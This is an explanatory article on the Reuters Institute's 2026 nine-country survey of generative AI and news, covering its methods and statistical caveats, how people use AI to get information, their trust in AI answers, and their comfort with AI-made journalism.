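# The Reuters Institute's 2026 nine-country survey on AI and news

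## How the survey was done and how to read its figures

In August and September 2026, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The institute found that people increasingly use generative AI to get information, and that only 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

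The Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, has now run the survey three times to find out how people use generative AI and what they think of its use in journalism. Felix Simon, the Institute's research fellow in AI and news, wrote the 2026 report with Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor of communication at the University of Copenhagen, and Richard Fletcher, the Institute's director of research. The polling company YouGov put the questions to respondents and collected their answers.

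### Countries and dates

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries. Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US are the core countries of the series and also took part in 2024 and 2025. Australia, Finland and Norway joined in 2026. Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) reported the first wave in *What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI*, and Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) reported the second in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*.

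| Wave | Countries | Fieldwork | Respondents | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 28 March to 30 April 2024 | 12,217 | May 2024 |
| 2025 | 6 | 5 June to 15 July 2025 | 12,565 | October 2025 |
| 2026 | 9 | 14 August to 28 September 2026 | about 18,000 | late October 2026 |

The 2026 fieldwork dates and the figure of about 2,000 people per country come from the media scholar Fabio Giglietto's summary of the report in his online reading notes, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

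Most of the attention came later still. Simon (2026) presented the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, published on 10 November on Nieman Lab, a Harvard website about the future of journalism. A headline from mid-November therefore describes people's habits in late summer. The delay matters a little because use is growing fast. In the core countries, weekly use of standalone AI systems (products such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that people open on purpose) rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, or more than one percentage point a month.

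The waves are also further apart than their yearly labels suggest. About 14 months passed between the first and second waves, and again between the second and third. Simon and colleagues were therefore rounding down when they wrote in 2025 that weekly use had gone from 18% to 34% "in just one year". The fieldwork dates are a better basis for comparing this growth with that of another technology.

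Part of the 2026 questionnaire tested what people know about AI. According to fg-zettelkasten, the researchers used the SAIL4ALL scale, a set of 52 statements to mark as true or false. Each respondent got only some of the statements, and the analysts combined the answers afterwards. This method, called matrix sampling, keeps the questionnaire short and works well for comparing groups, but it gives only a rough score for any one person. According to Giglietto's notes, ChatGPT 6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 helped with the analysis and drafting, and people reviewed the output.

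### Quotas, weights and the people who are missing

YouGov used a quota sample in each country rather than a random one. It took volunteers until the sample matched the country's population on chosen traits, which in 2025 were age group, gender, region and political leaning. If 52% of a country's adults are women, for example, a sample of 2,000 includes about 1,040 women, and YouGov fills the remaining places with men.

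Quotas rarely fill perfectly, so YouGov then weights the data. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults are 55 or older but only 30% of the sample is. Each older respondent then counts as 1.33 people and each younger one as 0.86. If 20% of the older group and 50% of the younger group use AI every week, the raw result is 41% and the weighted result is 38%. (These numbers are invented, but the age gap is realistic: in 2025 weekly use was 59% among people aged 18 to 24 and 20% among those 55 and over.)

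Weighting can correct a sample only for the traits that the pollster weights on. A 70-year-old who has joined an online survey panel is probably more at ease with computers than most people of 70, and giving that person's answers more weight doesn't correct for the difference. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that online samples under-represent people who are not online, who tend to be older, poorer and less educated. They also acknowledge that the samples contain too many people who are well educated and active in social and political life, because people opt in to survey panels.

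The published figures for AI use are probably somewhat too high, because people who never go online can hardly use ChatGPT and more educated people use AI slightly more. The direction of the error is less certain for comfort with AI-made news. Younger people are more comfortable with it, which suggests that a sample with more older people who are offline would show a figure even lower than 12%, but nobody has measured how the people the survey missed would answer.

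The method may have changed slightly in 2026. fg-zettelkasten lists education among that year's quotas, in addition to the four traits used in 2025. If the earlier samples included too many graduates and the new one does not, the change would have slightly lowered measured AI use, and the figures would, if anything, understate the growth since 2025.

The survey's figures can be roughly compared with official statistics from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. National statistical institutes collect the data for Eurostat face to face, by telephone or online. In 2025 they surveyed around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), and asked whether they had used a generative AI tool to create content in the last three months. In Denmark 48% had, Euronews (2025) reported, while the Reuters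 Institute's figure for weekly use that summer was 34%. The two results are compatible, since someone who used ChatGPT once, two months earlier, counts as a user for Eurostat but not as a weekly user for the Institute. The comparison does not show whether YouGov's panel is biased, because the two surveys cover different periods and age ranges and ask different questions.

### Why 2 points do not count

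With a random sample, a pollster can calculate how far chance alone is likely to move a result. Take 24%, the average share of respondents who had seen a notice in the past week that content was made with AI. If 24% of 2,000 randomly chosen people in one country gave that answer, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 2,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 22% and 26%.

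The usual formula for a margin of error holds only if everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. In a panel of volunteers, nobody knows those chances, and people who never joined had none. Simon and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb instead of a conventional margin of error. They do not normally treat differences of 2 percentage points or less as meaningful, and they generally leave them out of the text. In the 2025 report, for example, comfort with AI that edits spelling and grammar had gone from 53% to 55%, and the report described such figures as "very similar" to those of the year before. It did report an increase in comfort with AI that writes headlines, which had gone from 38% to 41%. fg-zettelkasten confirms the same rule for 2026.

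The random-sample formula can still be used to check the rule. A comparison of two years includes the chance error of both samples. In a single country, this gives a margin of about 2.6 points for a change in a result near 24%, and about 3.1 points for one near 50%. A change of 3 points in Denmark or Japan may therefore be noise. For an average of six countries, the margin for a change in a result near 24% is only roughly 1.1 points, so the rule is stricter there than chance error alone requires.

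That strictness is sensible because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the bias of a volunteer panel. If the panel over-represents keen internet users by the same amount every year, each year's figures will be wrong but the change between years will be roughly right. If that amount varies, the survey can show a false trend of a percentage point or two, which no calculation from the sample size will reveal.

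Results for small groups require more caution than the rule provides. The 2025 survey had 1,214 respondents aged 18 to 24 across the core countries, or about 200 per country. Under the formula for random samples, a result of 59% among 200 people has a margin of error of almost 7 percentage points either way.

Some percentages refer to only part of the sample. In 2025, 54% of those who used AI for news used it to get the latest news. Only 6% of respondents used AI for news, so the 54% amounted to about 3% of the whole sample.

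### Averages of countries

The headline figures are averages of national results, in which each country counts about the same. In 2025, weekly AI use was 28% in the UK, 36% in the US, 27% in France, 34% in Denmark, 26% in Japan and 51% in Argentina. The average of these six figures is the published 34%. Denmark, with about six million people, counts as much as the United States, so the average does not estimate the share of the countries' combined population that uses AI.

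A single country can change the average considerably. Without Argentina, the 2025 average would have been 30%. Use in Argentina rose from 21% to 51% between the first two waves, while use in the US rose from 31% to 36%, so "use nearly doubled" was accurate for the average but not for Americans.

The 2026 survey added Australia, Finland and Norway, so its nine-country averages are not directly comparable with the six-country averages from earlier years. Suppose that 62% of people in the six core countries hold some opinion in both 2025 and 2026, and that the figure in the three new countries averages 77%. The nine-country average for 2026 is then (6 × 62 + 3 × 77) / 9 = 67%. This looks like a rise of 5 points, well beyond the 2-point rule, although the figure for the six core countries has not changed.

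The 77% is invented, but the other two numbers come from the real survey series. In 2025, 62% of respondents in the core countries were comfortable with news made entirely by human journalists. For 2026, fg-zettelkasten gives 67% without stating whether that covers six countries or nine. Until that is clear, we can't treat the difference as a rise in comfort. The three new countries quite possibly account for part of it. In 2025, the gap between comfort with human-made and with AI-made news was especially large in Denmark and smaller in Japan and Argentina, and two of the new countries are Denmark's Nordic neighbours.

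The new countries could also distort figures on AI use. In Eurostat's 2025 data, Euronews found that 56% of people in Norway used generative AI, the highest share among 33 European countries. The share was 46% in Finland and about a third in the EU as a whole.

The researchers calculate trends only for the six core countries, to avoid comparing figures from different sets of countries. Abu-Fadel (2026) is less careful in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, a trade article that an AI system drafted and a human editor revised. It reports that 38% of people "across nine countries" used generative AI for information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, but the two earlier figures come from six countries. Simon gives the same three numbers with the vaguer phrase "across countries". Since they form a trend, the 38% most likely refers to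 the core countries too.

Elsewhere his article states how many countries its figures cover. The 51% for weekly use and the 9% for getting news through AI come from six countries. The 24% who had seen an AI label and the 67% who had not used an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf) come from nine. Even the nine countries are a narrow sample. All are democracies, most are rich, only one is in Asia, and none is in Africa.

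### What people can report about themselves

The survey's figures are based on what people reported, so they depend on how each question was worded. To measure weekly use, the 2025 questionnaire listed 13 AI systems and asked how often people typically used each. Someone who uses only systems missing from the list is not counted in the weekly total. For particular purposes, such as getting information, the questionnaire asked what people had tried in the last week, "even if it didn't work", so a failed attempt to look something up counts as use.

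Memory is another source of error, especially for AI that people come across without looking for it. In 2025 the researchers asked whether respondents had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the last week. In France 29% said they had, although Google had not yet introduced its AI overviews there. Some may have used another search engine that showed such answers, while others may have mistaken an ordinary text box for AI or misremembered. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and answer no after reading an AI summary without recognising it.

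Data on actual behaviour avoid these problems but have other limits. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by OECD.AI, used visitor counts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from the web-traffic company SimilarWeb. In February 2026, over half of people aged 25 to 34 in the countries covered used these chatbots, compared with about 8% of those 65 and over. These counts do not depend on people's memory, and they show the same steep age gradient as the Reuters Institute's surveys. But they do not show whether visitors wanted news or something else, or whether they believed the answers, so researchers still need surveys to study purposes and opinions.

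Some questions are about things respondents are unlikely to know. In 2025, a third of them thought editors always or often check AI output before publishing it. Few people have been inside a newsroom, so the figure measures their confidence in editors rather than how often editors check.

Respondents are the best available source on their own comfort, but it is harder to tell what their answers refer to. The researchers asked how comfortable people were "in general" with using news produced in various ways, from entirely by AI to entirely by a human journalist. The 12% combines those who felt very or somewhat comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and the rest may include people with no strong feeling either way. Respondents judged a description without seeing an article, and many may never have knowingly read one written by AI. Some may also have given the answer that seemed more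 respectable, a risk that Simon and colleagues acknowledge for all their questions about beliefs and attitudes.

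## How people use AI to get information

Weekly use of standalone AI systems in the core countries has nearly tripled since 2024. Daily use has also grown, and more people use AI to look things up. News is still a small part of what people use AI for.

| Average share of respondents in the six core countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a standalone AI system weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
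| Use one daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used AI to get information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Use AI for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

### Weekly and daily use

Daily use has grown even faster than weekly use. Based on the figures in fg-zettelkasten, daily users made up about 39% of weekly users in 2024 and about 55% in 2026, so existing users are probably using AI more often, while new users join. ChatGPT is still well ahead of its competitors, and the share of people who use it weekly rose from 22% to 34% in a year. The average weekly AI user now uses about two systems.

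In his blog post *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI*, Nielsen compares this growth with that of earlier technologies. Generative AI took less than four years to reach half the population of these high-income countries. Judging by adoption in the United States, that is much faster than the internet, faster than smartphones and about as fast as social media. The comparison slightly favours AI, because people had to buy a smartphone before they could use one, while ChatGPT has a free version that runs on devices they already own. Most users stay with free versions. Alexander (2026), in *How people use AI in 2026*, a newsletter article that reproduces passages of the Reuters Institute's report, writes that 18% of people across the nine countries have paid access. About 10% pay with their own money and 9% have access through work or school.

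In the US, 49% of respondents use a standalone AI system weekly. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that about half of American adults use AI chatbots. This gives the survey's figure some support, although the article may not be referring to weekly use.

Besides the young and the well educated, people with higher incomes and those in more highly skilled occupations are more likely to use AI.

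Few people use AI agents, which can do tasks such as making a booking instead of only answering questions. Across the nine countries, 67% of respondents had not used an agent in the past week, 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had tried one only to experiment. Simon concludes that agents have not become mainstream, which is fair, but the 14% who used one for a real task is more than the 8% who use AI for news in the same countries. The 14% figure is uncertain because many people who give a chatbot a task may not know that the industry calls this an agent.

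### Research, advice and factual questions

Getting information is now the most common use of generative AI. In the week before the survey, 38% of respondents had used it to get information (35% in the US), and 31% to create media such as text or images.

In the core countries, 38% of respondents had used AI to get information, including 24% who had used it to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions. These shares overlap because many people use AI for more than one of these purposes.

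Simon describes researching a topic and answering factual questions as equivalents of search, because people have long used search engines for both. Advice is somewhat different, because a search for help with a difficult landlord leads to pages written for tenants in general, while a chatbot can respond to the details of one tenant's case and answer follow-up questions.

### Why news stays small

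Only 9% of respondents in the core countries of the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey use AI for news, and 8% do across all nine countries. The share rose in every country, a little more in Japan than in some others and a little less in the UK and France.

Use of AI for news has roughly kept pace with its use for information in relative terms. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people using AI for news tripled, while the share using it for information grew about three and a half times. The number of news users equalled 27% of the number of information seekers in 2024 and 24% in 2026, a difference that rounding alone could produce. News use grew much less in percentage points, by 6 points against 27 for information, because it started from a lower base.

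The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* says that use of chatbots for news is growing more slowly than use of AI tools in general, a conclusion that the Global Investigative Journalism Network quotes. In the core countries, chatbot use for news rose by fewer percentage points, but both kinds of use roughly tripled in two years.

News has been a minor use of AI chatbots from the start. One likely reason is that a chatbot normally responds only when prompted, and people can't ask about an event they haven't heard of. On social media, people often come across news while looking for something else. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital News Report*, makes this comparison and describes getting news from a chatbot as more deliberate.

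Because of the survey's wording, the 9% figure may also understate how often people use AI to understand current events. Someone who asks ChatGPT why petrol has become more expensive is asking about the news, but may well think of it as a factual question.

The 2026 *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026) is based on a much larger YouGov survey, of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (mostly countries). Its chapter on chatbots, published in June, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year. That is close to the 9% in the nine-country survey, which found the same rise of 3 percentage points. The two results aren't fully independent, because the same institute and polling company carried out both surveys and any bias in YouGov's panels could affect both. But the larger survey does show that the low figure is not limited to a few rich countries. Most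 of the growth it found came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through platforms.

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 nine-country survey, only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news, so most people who use chatbots for news use them in addition to other sources. Chatbot use for news was more common among the most intensive news consumers (18%) than among people who get news once a day (7%), and more common in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%).

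In the 45 markets surveyed about tasks, 42% of people who used chatbots for news had asked a follow-up question about a story. 35% had used one to get the latest news, 34% to summarise news, 33% to judge whether a source was reliable and 30% to make news easier to understand. Follow-up questions were the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets. The exceptions seem to reflect local habits. Getting the latest news came first in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators, and summaries came first in Canada and the UK. Checking sources ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom.

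If about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news and 35% of those use them to get the latest news, only 3% or 4% of all respondents get the latest news from chatbots in a given week.

### AI answers inside other services

Many people also come across AI without opening a chatbot. The researchers call this incidental AI exposure, and it happens mainly in search engines. Google and Bing now often show AI-written text alongside their links. Across the nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI answers, summaries or assistants in a search engine in the past week, while 25% had come across AI on a phone, tablet or computer and 21% on social media or in messaging apps. News sites also have their own AI features. Only 20% had not seen AI in any of these places, and 9% did not know.

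In the passages that Alexander quotes, the Institute concludes that AI in search is more common than active use of standalone systems. This is probably right, but the evidence is less clear than the headline figures suggest. The 57% for AI in search comes from nine countries, and the 51% for standalone systems comes from six. The 57% also includes deliberate use, as the Institute acknowledges. It counts people who chose to open a search engine's AI assistant as well as those who only scrolled past a summary, so the share whose exposure was purely incidental must be lower.

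The 54% who had seen AI search answers in 2025 is an average for the six core countries, and France lowered it, so comparing it with the 57% could mislead. PPC Land's *public trust in ai generated news remains low despite rising usage* lists some of the national results: 70% in Argentina, 64% in the UK, 61% in the US and 29% in France, which did not yet have Google's AI Overviews. Without France, the 2025 average would have been about 59%.

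The change in countries could account for most of the apparent rise. If exposure in the core countries had not changed at all, and the three new countries had matched that average of 59%, the nine-country figure for 2026 would have been

(6 × 54 + 3 × 59) / 9 ≈ 56%.

France may have lowered the 2026 average as well. According to a footnote in the Reuters Institute's chapter, France was still the only market in the *Digital News Report* without AI Overviews in March 2026. Fieldwork for the nine-country survey began five months later.

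Other evidence does point to growth, at least in the US. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that 65% of adults came across such summaries at least sometimes. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) put the share at 77% in December. Pew's percentages are not comparable with the Institute's, because Pew asked how often people see summaries, while the Institute asked whether they had seen one in the past week. The 12-point increase is still informative, since both Pew figures come from the same country and research organisation.

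All of these surveys depend on people noticing what they see. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) instead examines search results directly. The researchers drew a random sample of queries from nine collections of real user searches and recorded how often an AI answer appeared. They found AI answers in only 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 by 2025 (a count that must include territories). In most of those 229, an AI answer appeared for 55% to 70% of the queries.

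If 60% of searches produce an AI answer, someone who makes five unrelated searches in a week has a 99% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99). Even in countries where search engines offer AI answers, a far smaller share of respondents reported seeing one in 2025. Some of them may not search every week, and others may mostly type in the names of websites, which may produce fewer AI answers than full questions do. But much of the difference is probably due to people who saw an AI answer and didn't recognise or remember it. The survey's figure for search may therefore understate how many people AI answers reach while overstating purely incidental exposure.

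AI-generated answers in search results don't necessarily contain the day's news. Google turns off AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories, and shows a row of articles from news organisations instead. A search for the background to a story can still produce an AI Overview.

### Convenience comes before reliability

When asked why they use AI, 64% of respondents chose getting an answer faster and more easily, 56% chose being able to interact with it in ordinary language, and only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Respondents could evidently choose more than one reason, and Simon does not state how many countries these figures cover. He calls AI systems "friction-reducing machines" and argues that trust is not central to why people rely on them.

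The *Digital News Report* found a somewhat different order for news, with 42% of respondents naming more depth or explanation as a reason for using chatbots and 39% naming speed. About a third valued each of several other functions, such as summaries of complicated stories (36%) and translation (33%). The lists of possible answers differed, so these results do not show that people care less about speed when they want news. The answers are still consistent with the popularity of follow-up questions.

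The chapter also seems to contradict Simon on trust. It found that people who trust chatbots for news are several times more likely to get news from them, and that use is higher in markets where trust is higher. The relationship is weaker for social media. According to the chapter, this suggests that trust plays an important role in whether people use chatbots for news at all.

Both findings can be true if people need a minimum level of trust in a chatbot before they will use it. Once its answers seem good enough, speed may decide whether they ask it or search for themselves. The 21% is consistent with this explanation, since a person can trust an answer without thinking it more reliable than a newspaper. The correlation could also arise because people come to trust chatbots after using them and finding the answers satisfactory. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot show which explanation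 is right.

### Users trust the answers more than the public does

Most people who use AI for information trust what it tells them. Across the nine countries, 75% of those who had used it to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who had asked for advice and 72% of those who had used it for news. Few in any group expressed distrust.

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 nine-country survey on AI and news, 8% of respondents use AI for news, and 72% of that group trust the result. They make up about 6% of the whole sample, so the 72% figure does not describe trust among the general public. The other 92% did not answer from experience of using AI for news, and many of them may avoid it because they distrust it. Nielsen describes much of the public as undecided or distrusting.

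The *Digital News Report* asked users and non-users alike whether they trust news from AI chatbots. Only 20% of all respondents did, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among users the figure was 44%, and among non-users 17%. These numbers also indicate who the "users" are. If they make up a share *u* of the sample, then

44*u* + 17(1 − *u*) = 20,

which gives *u* ≈ 0.11. That is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news and far below the share who use chatbots for anything, so the 44% most likely describes people who use them for news.

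In one survey, 72% of such people trust AI, compared with 44% in the other. The surveys covered different sets of countries, and respondents probably had different things in mind. The nine-country survey asked people about the output they had received for a particular purpose, while "news from AI chatbots" is a broader category that includes products they have never tried and stories they never asked about. Given the size of the gap, each figure is best quoted with the question respondents were asked.

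People also seem to trust AI less when they did not choose to use it. In 2025, Simon and colleagues found that about half of those who had seen AI search answers trusted them. Some of these people would never have opened a chatbot, so the results for chatbot users don't include their doubts.

In the survey, 37% of all respondents across the nine countries trusted ChatGPT, 27% Gemini, 18% Copilot and 13% Claude. More people trusted each of these products than distrusted it, but distrust slightly exceeded trust for DeepSeek, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Grok. A low trust percentage does not necessarily mean that people distrust a product, since many have no opinion of products they have never used.

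Trust in AI does not always rise with use. Among people aged 18 to 24 in the core countries, net trust in ChatGPT (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) fell by 13 percentage points in a year. If the 2026 survey reached as many young people as the 2025 one, chance error under the random-sample formula would account for at most about 8 of those points. Young people still trust ChatGPT more than the over-45s do. According to fg-zettelkasten, people who scored higher on the knowledge test had heard of more AI systems, but they used and trusted AI slightly less than others who were equally aware of those systems. The researchers link this to knowing more about AI's limitations.

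### Less searching and fewer visits to news

People who use AI for information say they now use other sources less, with a larger drop for search engines than for news. Simon cites Nielsen's comment that the growth of AI is taking use away from search as well as from what news sites offer, and suggests that large technology companies, like publishers, may have reason to worry.

It makes sense that searching would decline more than news use. Many more people use AI to research topics and check facts than to get news, and they would otherwise have used a search engine for those tasks. The decline in searching may also explain some of the decline in news use, because people who don't search don't come across articles in the results.

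These are people's own impressions of how their habits have changed, and they come only from those who use AI for information. They don't measure how many searches disappeared. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, reports Similarweb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, and also covers research that found fewer searches and fewer clicks. Both can be true, since someone who used to make 50 searches a week and now makes 30 is still a Google user. Similarweb's finding rules out a mass departure from Google but is compatible with what the survey's respondents reported.

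Nielsen also used desktop browsing data from the National Internet Observatory to examine how Americans divide their time online. ChatGPT accounted for 1.47% of that time, while Google Search, Amazon, Yahoo Mail and Outlook together accounted for 9.73%. He notes that the data exclude phones and that time is an imperfect measure of a tool whose main appeal is saving time.

Publishers have a large stake in whether people who read an AI answer go on to the articles behind it. In 2025, a third of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, while 28% rarely or never did. In 2026, the Reuters Institute asked a similar question in 27 markets for its chapter on chatbots. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often click through to news sources from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure was 1%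 in the UK and 8% in South Korea.

The 4% figure is low mainly because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. That means between a third and a half of these users say they click often. These are again people's own reports, not a count of actual visits, so they may not reflect how often people really click.

Chatbot users who click through to a source give somewhat different reasons from people who click through from search or social media. Wanting more detail is the most common reason in all three groups, but fewer chatbot users give it (51%, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users). Chatbot users are more likely to click because they want to verify the news or find out more about the source, which suggests that they do not always trust the chatbot's answer.

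## How comfortable people are with news made by AI

Weekly use of standalone AI systems grew by half between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed at 12%. Many more are comfortable when a journalist leads the work and AI only helps, and many accept AI for particular newsroom jobs, such as correcting spelling.

### Four ways of making news

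The researchers asked respondents how comfortable or uncomfortable they were, "in general", with "using news produced in each of the following ways". The four ways were entirely by AI, mostly by AI with some human oversight, mostly by a journalist with help from AI, and entirely by a journalist. Respondents rated each one, so a person could be comfortable with all of them or with none.

In 2025, 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans and 12% with news made entirely by AI. The difference, called the comfort gap, was 50 percentage points.

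| Share comfortable with news made | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 14% | 12% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 58% | 62% | 67% |
| Comfort gap (percentage points) | 44 | 50 | 55 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are averages of the six core countries. The 2024 figures are calculated from the year-on-year changes that Simon and colleagues reported in 2025, so they may be off by a point due to rounding. The 2026 figures, including the 67% from fg-zettelkasten, may also cover the three new countries.

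Coats (2026), in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*, describes the 12% as unchanged since 2024. The 2024 figure was about 14%, but the description is reasonable because a fall of 2 points is too small to count as a change under the Institute's rule of thumb. The fall from 21% to 19% in comfort with news made mostly by AI is also too small to count. The comfort gap has therefore grown mainly because more people say they are comfortable with news made by humans, not because people have turned against AI.

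The three countries that joined in 2026 could have caused some of that increase, but the Norwegian results make it unlikely that they caused all of it. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Flest betaler for KI i Norge*, an article in the Norwegian trade paper Journalisten, reports that 66% of Norwegians were comfortable with news made entirely by journalists. Suppose that 67% is the average of all nine countries and that comfort in the core countries stayed at 62%. Australia and Finland would then have to average

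(9 × 67 − 6 × 62 − 66) / 2 = 82.5%.

That is more than 16 points above Norway, which seems too high. If Australia and Finland averaged 72% instead, the figure for the core countries would be 65.5%, or 3 to 4 points more than in 2025. If the 67% covers only the core countries, their figure rose by 5 points. Comfort with human journalism has therefore probably grown, but it is uncertain by how much.

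In 2025, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made by AI, 21% with news made by AI with human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a human journalist with some help from AI, and 62% with news made without AI. Who leads the work seems to matter much more than whether a person oversees it, though even a supporting role for AI makes many people less comfortable.

In 2025, an average of 62% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. At least 50% were therefore comfortable with human-made news but not with AI-made news.

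### How many people object

Some of the 88% who did not say they were comfortable with news made entirely by AI are neutral or unsure. The headline of Abu-Fadel's article, that audiences "still reject AI-made news", therefore overstates this result. In 2025, 38% of respondents did not say they were comfortable with news made entirely by human journalists, but few of them can have meant that journalists should stop producing news.

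Answers to another question suggest that the neutral group is large. In 2026 the researchers asked whether the use of generative AI in various sectors would make society better or worse. Nielsen writes that between a quarter and a third of respondents chose neither, and others said they did not know. In Norway, 37% expected the news media's use of AI to make society worse, 25% expected it to make society better, and the remaining 38% expected neither or were unsure.

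In the Institute's 2024 Digital News Report, 52% of respondents in the US and 63% in the UK said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly with AI. The rest were comfortable, neutral or unsure. Discomfort with news made entirely by AI is presumably higher, since fewer people are comfortable with it. These results are more than two years old, although attitudes have changed little since.

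Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asked about trust instead of comfort. In its 2026 news survey, 56% of people said they trust news less when AI has written it. Comparing trust in AI-written news with trust in other news can give a different result from rating comfort. People may trust AI-written news slightly less and still feel comfortable using it. People who distrust all news equally would not be among Ofcom's 56%, but they would not count as comfortable in the Reuters Institute's survey either. Even so, Ofcom's figure is only seven points below the 63% of Britons who were uncomfortable in 2024.

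Ofcom found that 21% of UK adults had used AI for news in a month, while in the Institute's core countries 9% had done so in a week. Some of the difference must come from the longer period, which captures more occasional users, and the rest could come from how each survey defined using AI for news.

The Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, and the University of Minnesota polled Americans in 2025. Nearly half did not want news from generative AI, and about a fifth thought publishers should not use AI at all. "News from generative AI" could mean an article that a newspaper produced with AI or an answer from ChatGPT, so the question is broader than the Reuters Institute's. Wanting publishers to avoid AI completely is a much stronger opinion than being uncomfortable with news made by AI, so it is not surprising that fewer people hold it.

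The wording differs in each of these surveys, but roughly half to two-thirds of people in both countries clearly object when asked about AI producing the news, which is well below 88%.

### Which tasks people accept

In 2025 the researchers also asked about twelve newsroom tasks. For each, respondents said how comfortable they were with AI doing most of the work under some human oversight, and how often they thought the news media already used AI this way.

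| Task done mostly by AI | Comfortable | Think it happens always or often |
|---|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% | 51% |
| Translation | 53% | 49% |
| Making charts and infographics | 47% | 44% |
| Data analysis | 45% | 46% |
| Writing a headline | 41% | 37% |
| Turning text into audio or video, or the reverse | 39% | 35% |
| Researching a story | 38% | 38% |
| Creating a generic illustration | 35% | 36% |
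| Writing the text of an article | 33% | 34% |
| Rewriting an article for different people | 30% | 33% |
| Creating a realistic image when there is no photograph | 26% | 32% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% | 20% |

More people were uncomfortable than comfortable with the tasks near the bottom of the table. Simon and colleagues distinguish between back-end tasks, which the audience does not notice, and uses that directly affect what people read or watch. This distinction explains the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Readers never see a reporter's research, yet slightly fewer people were comfortable with AI doing it than with AI writing headlines.

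People may also be less comfortable with uses of AI that could mislead them. A generic illustration and a realistic image are equally visible, but 35% were comfortable with the illustration and only 26% with the image, which readers could mistake for a photograph. People may have the same worry about an artificial presenter.

The table also shows that comfort depends on how the survey describes AI's role. While 33% of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article under some human oversight, only 21% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight. The phrase "news made mostly by AI" may suggest that AI also chose the story and gathered the facts. This 12-point difference is much larger than the change since 2024 in comfort with news made entirely by AI, which is about 2 points. A newspaper that lets AI draft articles from its reporters' notes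 could reasonably cite the 33%, the 21%, or even the 43% for news made mostly by journalists.

Simon and colleagues find it encouraging that people think journalists use AI mostly for the tasks people accept. Average acceptance and perceived use match closely across the twelve tasks, with realistic images as the main exception. But because these are averages, they don't show that the individuals who accept a use are the ones who believe it is common. The match could also arise because people guess what newsrooms do from what seems sensible to them.

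Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who thought journalists regularly use AI rose by at least 3 percentage points for every task the researchers asked about in both years. For spelling and grammar, it rose from 43% to 51%. People's comfort with AI in newsrooms hardly changed over the same period.

Comfort also varies by topic. In the 2024 survey, people were more comfortable with AI in arts and lifestyle news than in political and international news, where mistakes can do more harm. Abu-Fadel reports that discomfort in 2026 was especially high for commentary and opinion, and Aarli-Grøndalen reports the same for Norway.

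The result for opinion may have arisen because readers want an opinion to belong to someone. A column by an experienced politician or doctor is interesting partly because of who wrote it, and an AI system has no comparable career. Fear of factual mistakes does not easily explain the result, because a column usually depends less on newly gathered facts than a war report does.

### Differences between countries

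In 2025 the comfort gap was largest in the UK, followed by Denmark, France, the US and Japan, and smallest in Argentina. The gap appeared in most demographic groups, including young people. In 2026 respondents in all nine countries still preferred news with human involvement.

Countries where more people use AI do not necessarily have smaller comfort gaps. In 2025, weekly use was about the same in the UK and Japan, but the UK had the largest gap of the six countries and Japan the second smallest. In the 2026 survey, Norway had the second-highest weekly use, at 57%, after Argentina. 14% of Norwegians were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, within 2 points of the average, and their comfort gap was 52 points (66 − 14).

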